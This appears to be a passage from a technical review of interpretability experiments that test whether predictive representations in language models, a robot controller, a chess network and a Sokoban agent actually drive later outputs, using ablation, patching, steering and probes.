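The clearest ablation result on future words concerns a much shorter distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. Of their 458 examples, 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". The two smallest models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

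They used transcoders to find features for the coming noun. Transcoders are networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output through sparse features. They selected features that were active on "is" and that either promoted the noun or responded mainly to texts containing it. They set these features to zero in examples a model got right, and multiplied them by five in examples it got wrong.

Zeroing the features made the model less likely to choose "an" but hardly affected its choice of "a". Boosting them greatly improved performance on examples that needed "an", even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often failed without the boost.

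This design favours the expected result, because a disturbance can only worsen a correct answer but may improve a wrong one, so random features are needed as a comparison. Zeroing random features occasionally did harm too, but boosting them never repaired the failures, which makes the boosting result more convincing than the zeroing result.

The difference between "a" and "an" shows how an ablation can miss a feature's role. Features for the noun were about equally common whether the noun took "a" or "an". But "a" is the usual article in English, so a model that loses its information about "doctor" will probably still write "a doctor". An experimenter who tested only nouns like "doctor" would have concluded that the features had no effect on the article. Hanna and Ameisen also measured changes in probability, and the margin between "a" and "an" might have revealed a small effect on these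 examples.

The "accountant" feature seems to raise the score of "an" mostly through intermediate features, such as ones that promote "an" whatever the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether it instead raises the score directly, which would be a simpler explanation of these results. They repeated the edits while holding all the other features at their original values. Zeroing the feature then did less harm, and boosting it worsened performance as often as it improved it.

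Related tasks gave mixed results:

- In sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", features for the number 1 influenced the choice of "is" over "are" in much the same way.
- In ten Chinese sentences, the researchers exchanged noun features to change the measure word, which works like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". The largest model produced the other sentence's measure word in 52.2% of cases, and blocking the indirect routes roughly halved the effect.
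- In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", the edits did little, mainly because few features for the noun were active.

The sentences about dogs also show that a model can compute a later word correctly without fitting the earlier wording to it. Smaller models did the subtraction correctly but wrote the wrong verb before the number, as in "there are 1 dog".

These experiments provide good evidence of backward planning over one or two words. They measured the article or verb, which is the next token, so they provide less evidence about whether the same features cause the model to write the noun. In a separate test, boosting the noun features during unrelated stories often made the model write the noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" in front of it. The noun features can therefore promote their noun in a new setting without producing the article they help to choose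 in the original one.

### Changing a rhyme without changing how the line leads to it

Hanna and Ameisen next tested the same models on couplets, using 985 first lines. The largest model whose features they studied, with 14 billion parameters, completed about 60% of the couplets with an exact rhyme. They looked for features that represent the sound of the rhyme at the end of the first line. They multiplied these features by −3, then added the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. This kind of edit, called steering, pushes activations in a chosen direction, often beyond their normal range.

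In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the second line used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial effect given how often these models fail to rhyme at all. The edit also changed the middle of the line, and earlier than random sampling alone would have. These results left open whether the new wording prepared for the new rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen removed the final word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model complete each one while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often for both lines. The steered wording was therefore no better at leading to the new rhyme than the original, and they conclude that the models rarely plan backwards in couplets.

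This test may not detect weak planning. The edit injected a sound such as "-ight", which allows many final words, some of which would suit almost any line. Anthropic injected particular words, which constrain the wording much more. When Hanna and Ameisen steered models with features for single words such as "night" in simple stories, the largest model sometimes wrote phrases such as "in the night". But only about 10% of its outputs included the word, made sense and showed wording adapted to it.

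Their account of how Qwen-3 rhymes helps to explain why the middle of the line matters so little. Near the end of the second line, features that signal an approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Because this happens so late, there is little need to carry a chosen word through the whole line. On couplets that the models had previously completed correctly, suppressing these features cut the rate of rhyming below 20% in all but the smallest model, though the text remained fluent.

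### Words that are readable where patching has no effect

Hanna and Ameisen also found that, in one case, a probe could predict a later word from a position that hardly influenced that word. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They trained probes to predict the animal from the activation at the last token of the prompt. With four possible animals, the probes' F1 scores reached 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama-3-8B and almost 0.6 in Qwen3-8B. F1 combines the share of cases a probe finds with the share of its predictions that are correct, and random guessing would give about 0.25.

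They next replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the original animal stayed.

The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model has chosen an animal at that point. A story set beside a pond makes a frog likely, and a probe could be detecting the setting. The setting also remained in the unpatched part of the prompt, so the model could use it again when it came to name the animal. Patching one position tests whether the model's choice depends on it, and here the choice mostly did not.

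Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, report the clearest separation between prediction and use. They tested couplets in 14 models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the final word of the second line from activations at the end of the first. The final word came on average about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

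Probes at the line break did much better on couplets. In the largest model of each family, they also clearly beat probes at the first word of the second line, so the information wasn't simply accumulating as the model wrote. In the Gemma family, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

But a probe could succeed without finding a plan. If the model copies "fright" to the line break, the probe can learn that lines ending in "fright" are often followed by "night". Ma and Rui recognise that attention may gather this information at the line break even if nothing later uses it.

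To test whether the model used these representations, they patched between first lines that ended in near-synonyms with different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear". The rest of the line stayed the same, so the patch changed the rhyme but barely changed the meaning. The table shows how often the second line took the other rhyme when they patched one position in every layer. Each figure comes from 100 samples, 20 for each of five pairs.

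| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect peaked at 63% in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Around layer 30, patching the last word stopped working and patching the line break started working. This suggests that the model copies the information from the last word to the line break and then relies on the copy.

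How the models divide text into tokens doesn't fully explain the difference between them. Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them. But the smaller Gemma models use the same tokens as the largest one and, unlike it, show no effect at the line break.

Five pairs are too few to show how general the result is. No sample from Gemma-3-12B changed its rhyme, but if each pair either responds to patching or doesn't, five failures are still compatible with up to 45% of all such pairs responding. The steering results provide some reassurance, because they covered ten rhyme sounds and the edits were tested on different prompts from those used to calculate them. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and had no detectable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

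Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked the heads by how much weight each gave the last word. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none, but patching the top five together changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter version, replacing only the part of those five heads' output that came from the last word changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

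Testing heads one at a time would therefore have missed all five. The heads may compensate for one another, or a rhyme may change only once their combined effect is large enough. Counting changed rhymes can't separate these explanations, because it misses partial effects. The 90% figure is also rough, because the researchers chose five heads using the same five pairs and the interval extends past 100%.

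The results for Qwen agree with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that these models attend to the end of the first line when the rhyme is due. If the models get the sound from the last word, a second copy at the line break could predict the rhyme without influencing it, like unit B in the toy network. Patching alone doesn't establish that the copy has no influence. The original last word was still present when Ma and Rui patched the line break, so the copy could be a backup that matters only if the last word is unavailable. They also counted only changes from one rhyme to the other, so the copy could still influence which word the model chooses within a rhyme.

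### An experiment that would test for unused copies

Each kind of edit has so far provided evidence about a different claim. Ablation showed that Qwen-3 needs features for a coming noun to choose "an" reliably, but not to choose "a". Patching showed that the line break can determine the rhyme in one of 14 models. Steering showed that injected words can change whole lines in Haiku, and that injected sounds can change rhymes in Qwen-3 without the model preparing much for them. Because the models, units and output measures also differed, these results can't be combined into an estimate of how often predictive representations go unused.

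The evidence still lacks an ablation test at a position where patching has also been tried. Ma and Rui set the activation at the last word to zero as a control, but they counted only lines that took the other prompt's rhyme, which a vector of zeros can't supply. They didn't report whether the lines kept the original rhyme, and they didn't run this control at the line break.

An experiment on Gemma-3-27B could combine the two methods by controlling both positions at once. Suppose the first line ends in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. Three possible roles for the line break lead to different predictions about which word the second line will rhyme with.

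| Last word | Line break | If nothing uses the line break | If it is a backup | If it is the main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from "fear" | from "fright" | fear | fear | fright |
| from "fright" | from "fear" | fright | fright | fear |
| ablated | from "fright" | neither, except by chance | fright | fright |

The first two rows identify a main source, but only the third distinguishes an unused copy from a backup. Exchanging values can't make that distinction, but ablation can. The experimenter would have to fix the activations at both positions in every layer, or the model would recompute those at the line break from the altered last word. The experimenter should ablate with an average over many last words, then use a new probe to check that the rhyme is no longer readable there. Ablating both positions in a further run would show whether another part of the prompt still supplies the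 rhyme.

The experiment should measure the margin between words from the two rhymes, with the rest of the second line held fixed, so that small effects are visible. Letting the model write the line freely would then show whether the edits also change the wording that leads to the rhyme.

Gemma-3-27B is a good choice because its line break is already known to affect the rhyme. If the method failed to detect that, its null results elsewhere would be weak evidence of no effect. The experimenter would need to repeat the test on many later words in verse, code and ordinary prose to find out whether unused representations are common. The experimenter should select representations only by how much better a probe predicts each word than the visible text does, because choosing ones that already look causal would bias the answer. If 60 out of 100 representations had no effect above a threshold set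 in advance, the 95% interval for the share of unused ones would run from about 50% to 69%.

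## Whether early signs of a final answer or action drive it

A rhyme comes soon after the line break, but a model that reasons in writing may produce hundreds of tokens between a question and its final answer. An edit early in the reasoning can affect the answer by changing the rest of the written reasoning or the stored keys and values. If the edit is still active when the model produces the answer, it can also affect the answer token directly. So far, experiments on language models have mostly not separated these routes. Studies of robot controllers and game-playing networks, which avoid the complication of written text, have found both negative and positive results.

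### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and had them reason in writing before answering. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Their probe was the difference between the average activations before "yes" and "no" answers. The table shows how well the probe predicted the final answer and how much written reasoning helped the largest model.

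| Task | Probe AUROC, lowest to highest of five models | Accuracy of Gemma 2 9B without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4%, 87.8% |
| Is a social action acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8%, 88.6% |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8%, 89.0% |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4%, 89.6% |

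The AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. We would expect this if the models work out those answers as they write.

The probe seems to track the model's own answer and not just the truth. On anachronisms, it scored 0.988 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which answered correctly only 67% of the time. A probe that detected only real anachronisms would probably have scored far lower.

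Cox and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer straight away. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of answers changed, and they take this as support for the idea that the answer usually forms before the reasoning. But a model could also work out the answer when it reaches the ellipsis, so an answer that stays the same wasn't necessarily settled in advance. In Qwen 2.5 3B, none of 50 answers on logical deduction changed, although the probe's AUROC there was only 0.690.

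An early answer can still change. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed.

### Separating an early commitment from a push on the last token

Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer by adding a multiple of that direction to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. They compared this with adding a random orthogonal direction of equal length. Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers in every case tested. The gap was widest in the two largest models, where random edits flipped fewer answers. Strong random edits flipped about half of the answers, as we would expect if the model were guessing.

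Steering often changed the model's reasoning to support the new answer. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a premise to support a conclusion requires intact reasoning. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then gave the opposite conclusion. The researchers take this as evidence that steering can change the answer without acting through the written reasoning.

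A language model classified the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 flipped answers. The most common pattern, found in 108 of them, was false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Another 47 had false premises that supported the answer, and 40 had true premises that didn't. More than half of the sample therefore looks like damaged reasoning, though the sample included strong edits, which caused more of this damage. A direct push on the answer token would also produce true premises followed by the wrong conclusion.

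Cox and colleagues acknowledge this last problem. Their steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have biased the choice of answer token instead of changing an earlier commitment. They claim only that the direction is available before the reasoning and can influence the answer. Another limitation is that the steering began after the token from which the probe had read the answer, so the experiment never altered the activation used for the prediction.

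Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering before the answer phrase, but leave this to future work. The full experiment would have several conditions:

| Where to add the direction | A changed answer would show that |
|---|---|
| Answer phrase only | the direction can push on the answer directly |
| Reasoning only | the effect can reach the answer through the text or the stored activations |
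| Reasoning only, then give the altered text to an unedited model | the text is enough |
| Reasoning only, while forcing the model to keep its original text | the stored activations are enough |
| Last token of the prompt only | a state that exists before the reasoning can influence the answer |

The steering has to stop before the model states its conclusion in any form, because models often write something like "this is implausible" before they give the formal answer. If the answers still flipped when steering stopped that early, its direct effect on the last token couldn't fully explain the flips. If they flipped only when steering included the last token, the existing results would provide little evidence about commitment.

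All five conditions test whether the direction is sufficient. To test whether the answer normally depends on the early signal, the experimenter could set the value along the direction at the end of the prompt to its average, then let the model reason and answer without further intervention. A null result would be weak evidence against this dependence unless a new probe also failed to read the answer from the other prompt tokens.

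Cox and colleagues repeated the original experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The probe's AUROC on anachronisms was again above 0.9, but steering along its direction flipped barely more answers than steering along random directions. They suspect that this kind of training makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning. If so, the early signal would predict the answer but have little influence on it, like unit B, although steering a single direction may have been too weak a method for this model.

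### Features shared by direct and reasoned answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used ablation in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They ran each of five models twice on the same question, once answering directly and once answering after its own written reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active at the answer position in each run. They then subtracted the features common to both from the residual stream of the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

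Removing the shared features lowered this probability much more than any of three controls, each of which had an effect close to zero:

- an equal number of random features that were active in only one of the runs
- an equal number of random features that were active only in the direct run
- features active only in the direct run, chosen so that the subtracted vector was as long as the original one

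The third control matters most because it makes it unlikely that the large effect of removing the shared features came only from taking away more of the activation. Removing extra features from the direct run along with the shared ones made little further difference. The shared features were about as important in the run with written reasoning.

However, the features shared by the two runs may be little more than the most active ones. Removing the same number of features with the highest activations did slightly more harm, and a strongly active feature is probably more likely to appear in both runs. The amount of overlap between the runs also barely predicted the effect of ablation. An example with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median ablation effect, where 50% would mean no relationship.

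Wang and colleagues ablated the features at the answer position, after any reasoning had finished, which is a bigger limitation for the question of early signs. They also included only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed, so features that support the agreed answer could appear in both runs even if, in the second, the model took its answer entirely from the text. Their checks suggest that the features aren't merely labels for the answer, but don't show when the model settled on it. Ablating the same features at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to write, would be a more direct test.

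### A robot controller that makes little use of its forecasts

For robots, the later output is a movement and the early sign is information about what the scene will look like next. Fast-WAM, a robot-control model, has a video network that processes the current camera image and an action network that reads the video network's activations through attention and generates a short sequence of movements. The model also learns to predict future images during training, but it does not predict them when it controls the robot.

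*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the action network uses what the video network learns about the future. Linear probes on the video network could predict the main component of the coming change in the scene, explaining 69% of its variance at layer 0 and 89% at layer 20.

Much of that success could come from the present. Suppose a gripper is at position s and is about to move by a. Its next position is

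s + a + e,

where e is whatever the position and the movement don't determine, such as the effect of a drawer that sticks. An activation that holds only s and a predicts the next position well. Erasing it would change the robot's movement, but only because it holds the movement. An experimenter who didn't separate the parts would conclude that the robot relies on foresight.

Wang and colleagues therefore fitted a linear regression that predicts the change in the scene from the demonstrated action and the robot's current state, and kept only the remainder, which corresponds to e. They used iterative nullspace projection to find the 128 to 192 of 3,072 dimensions that encoded this remainder. They erased those dimensions, four layers at a time, from the activations that the action network reads, and left the video network unchanged.

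The table compares this with erasing random subspaces of the same size, chosen so that the activations vary as much along them. A shift of 1 is the typical difference between two unedited runs that start from different random noise.| Layers erased | Shift, future information | Shift, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 14–17 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 18–21 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 22–25 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
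| 26–29 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

Erasing the future information moved the actions more than random erasure did in all five windows, and by about three-quarters more in layers 18 to 21. It also made the squared error of the movements 1% to 16% larger than random erasure did. Wang and colleagues are therefore putting it a little too strongly when they call the two kinds of erasure nearly indistinguishable. Still, except in the last window, the shifts were well below what a new random seed causes. Fast-WAM seems to use this information slightly, far less than the probes' success would suggest.

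The experiment could underestimate how much the model uses its predictions of what will happen, for two reasons. First, the action network reads all thirty layers, so erasing the predictions from four of them leaves any copies in the others. Second, if the model chooses a movement because of a prediction, the two will be correlated, and regressing out the movement will also remove some of the prediction.

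RelayWAM, a second model, adds layers that pass information from the video network to the action network, increasing the parameter count by less than 0.6%. The same erasure markedly shifted its actions across layers 12 to 20. The test can therefore detect when a model uses the erased information, so insensitivity alone is unlikely to explain the weak result in Fast-WAM.

Training on future images helped even where the action network hardly read the forecasts, raising the base model's success rate on a standard set of simulated tasks from 81.9% to 97.6%. Presumably, learning to predict images also improves the video network's representation of the present scene. On a harder set with altered lighting, camera angles and layouts, the same training raised the success rate by 5.2 percentage points without RelayWAM's extra layers and by 15.6 with them.

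### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and picks a move in a single pass. They asked whether its choice depends on the third move of the best line, which is the player's next move after the opponent replies.

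They used about 22,500 puzzles with a single winning line that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not. For the patching experiment, they changed one detail of each board, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected the strong network's move but hardly affected the weak one's, so that the changes would have little effect on simple rules of thumb. They then copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

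In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role lowered them by only 0.55. (The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).)

Two ablations suggest that the information travels partly through one attention head, which often passes it from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so this can't be the only pathway.

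The other ablation tests whether the square matters only for its role in the present position, perhaps because it is already under attack. Some of the network's attention heads follow the moves of a particular piece. If the third move was a rook move, for example, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving its landing square only in the rook heads. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The effect would be unlikely to depend so specifically on the piece due to arrive at the square if the square mattered only for the present position.

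A probe also identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, against 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network evaluates several lines of play. How far and how strongly it looked ahead varied greatly with the position. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that seemed to call for looking ahead, so their results show that the network can look ahead but not how often it does.

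A signal that the network uses may still not determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the network's preferred move after each layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Probes could still identify the third move in these puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting the same attention weight again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.

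In one of these puzzles, a checkmate in two, the cut lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network preferred another move to the correct one both before and after the cut, so counting changed moves would have missed this effect.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the wrong moves to late layers that favor safe play. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of these puzzles, which supports their account. But in a broader set, the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles no layer had solved, so it must do more than keep the late layers from overriding answers the network had already found.

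### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Several studies examine a recurrent network that repeats its internal computation before each move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the network holds a plan in its hidden state, that the plan matches the eventual moves more closely with each repetition, and that altering the plan changes what the agent does.

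*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares probes on the network's hidden state with probes that see only the board, which shows how much a probe could infer from the present alone. The regression in the robot study has roughly the same purpose. The researchers also took a less capable version of the network and changed its hidden state along the probes' directions on levels with a shortcut. This redirected the agent very well. It was less effective at redirecting the boxes, but still significantly better than changing the hidden state along random directions.

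*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces how the network represents its future moves and builds the plan. It also describes earlier evidence that extra computation helps. Showing the network the first board ten times before it moved improved its solve rate by 4.7%.

### Why the results differ

Differences in training are one likely reason. Leela's training target came from a search through later moves, so reproducing it often requires taking those moves into account. A Sokoban agent does worse if it ignores the consequences of a push. Fast-WAM learned its movements from demonstrations and its forecasts from a separate objective, so it could get better at forecasting without the action network using the forecasts.

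But training pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Fast-WAM and RelayWAM had the same two objectives. They differed in how their networks were connected, and that changed both the effect of the erasure and the benefit of future training. This is the most direct evidence that architecture matters, although the extra layers also changed what the video network learned.

Architecture may matter in language models for a different reason. A chess network that chooses its move in one pass has to carry any look-ahead in its activations. A language model can write out intermediate steps and read them back, or look back at the prompt when it has to answer, as most models seem to look back at the end of the first line for a rhyme. An early activation can therefore predict the answer even if the model later gets the answer from somewhere else.

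The studies are hard to compare because they used different interventions. The chess experiments measured the log odds of one move. Cox and colleagues steered models and counted changed answers. Counting changed answers hides small effects, but steering can work through routes that the model doesn't normally use. Two comparisons use the same intervention in a positive and a negative case. One compares RelayWAM with Fast-WAM. The other compares the first five models that Cox and colleagues steered with GPT-OSS 20B, which differs from them in size and family as well as in training.

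The chess and robot studies also control for current information differently. A chess position fully determines the best line, so there is no remainder like e to isolate. Researchers can only compare the network with what a weaker network, an untrained one or a simple probe gets from the same board. A robot's next camera image depends partly on things other than its current state and action, so researchers can isolate that remainder and erase it. If they hadn't isolated it, Fast-WAM might have looked like another positive case. Repeating the erasure on the full change in the scene would show how much isolating the remainder matters.
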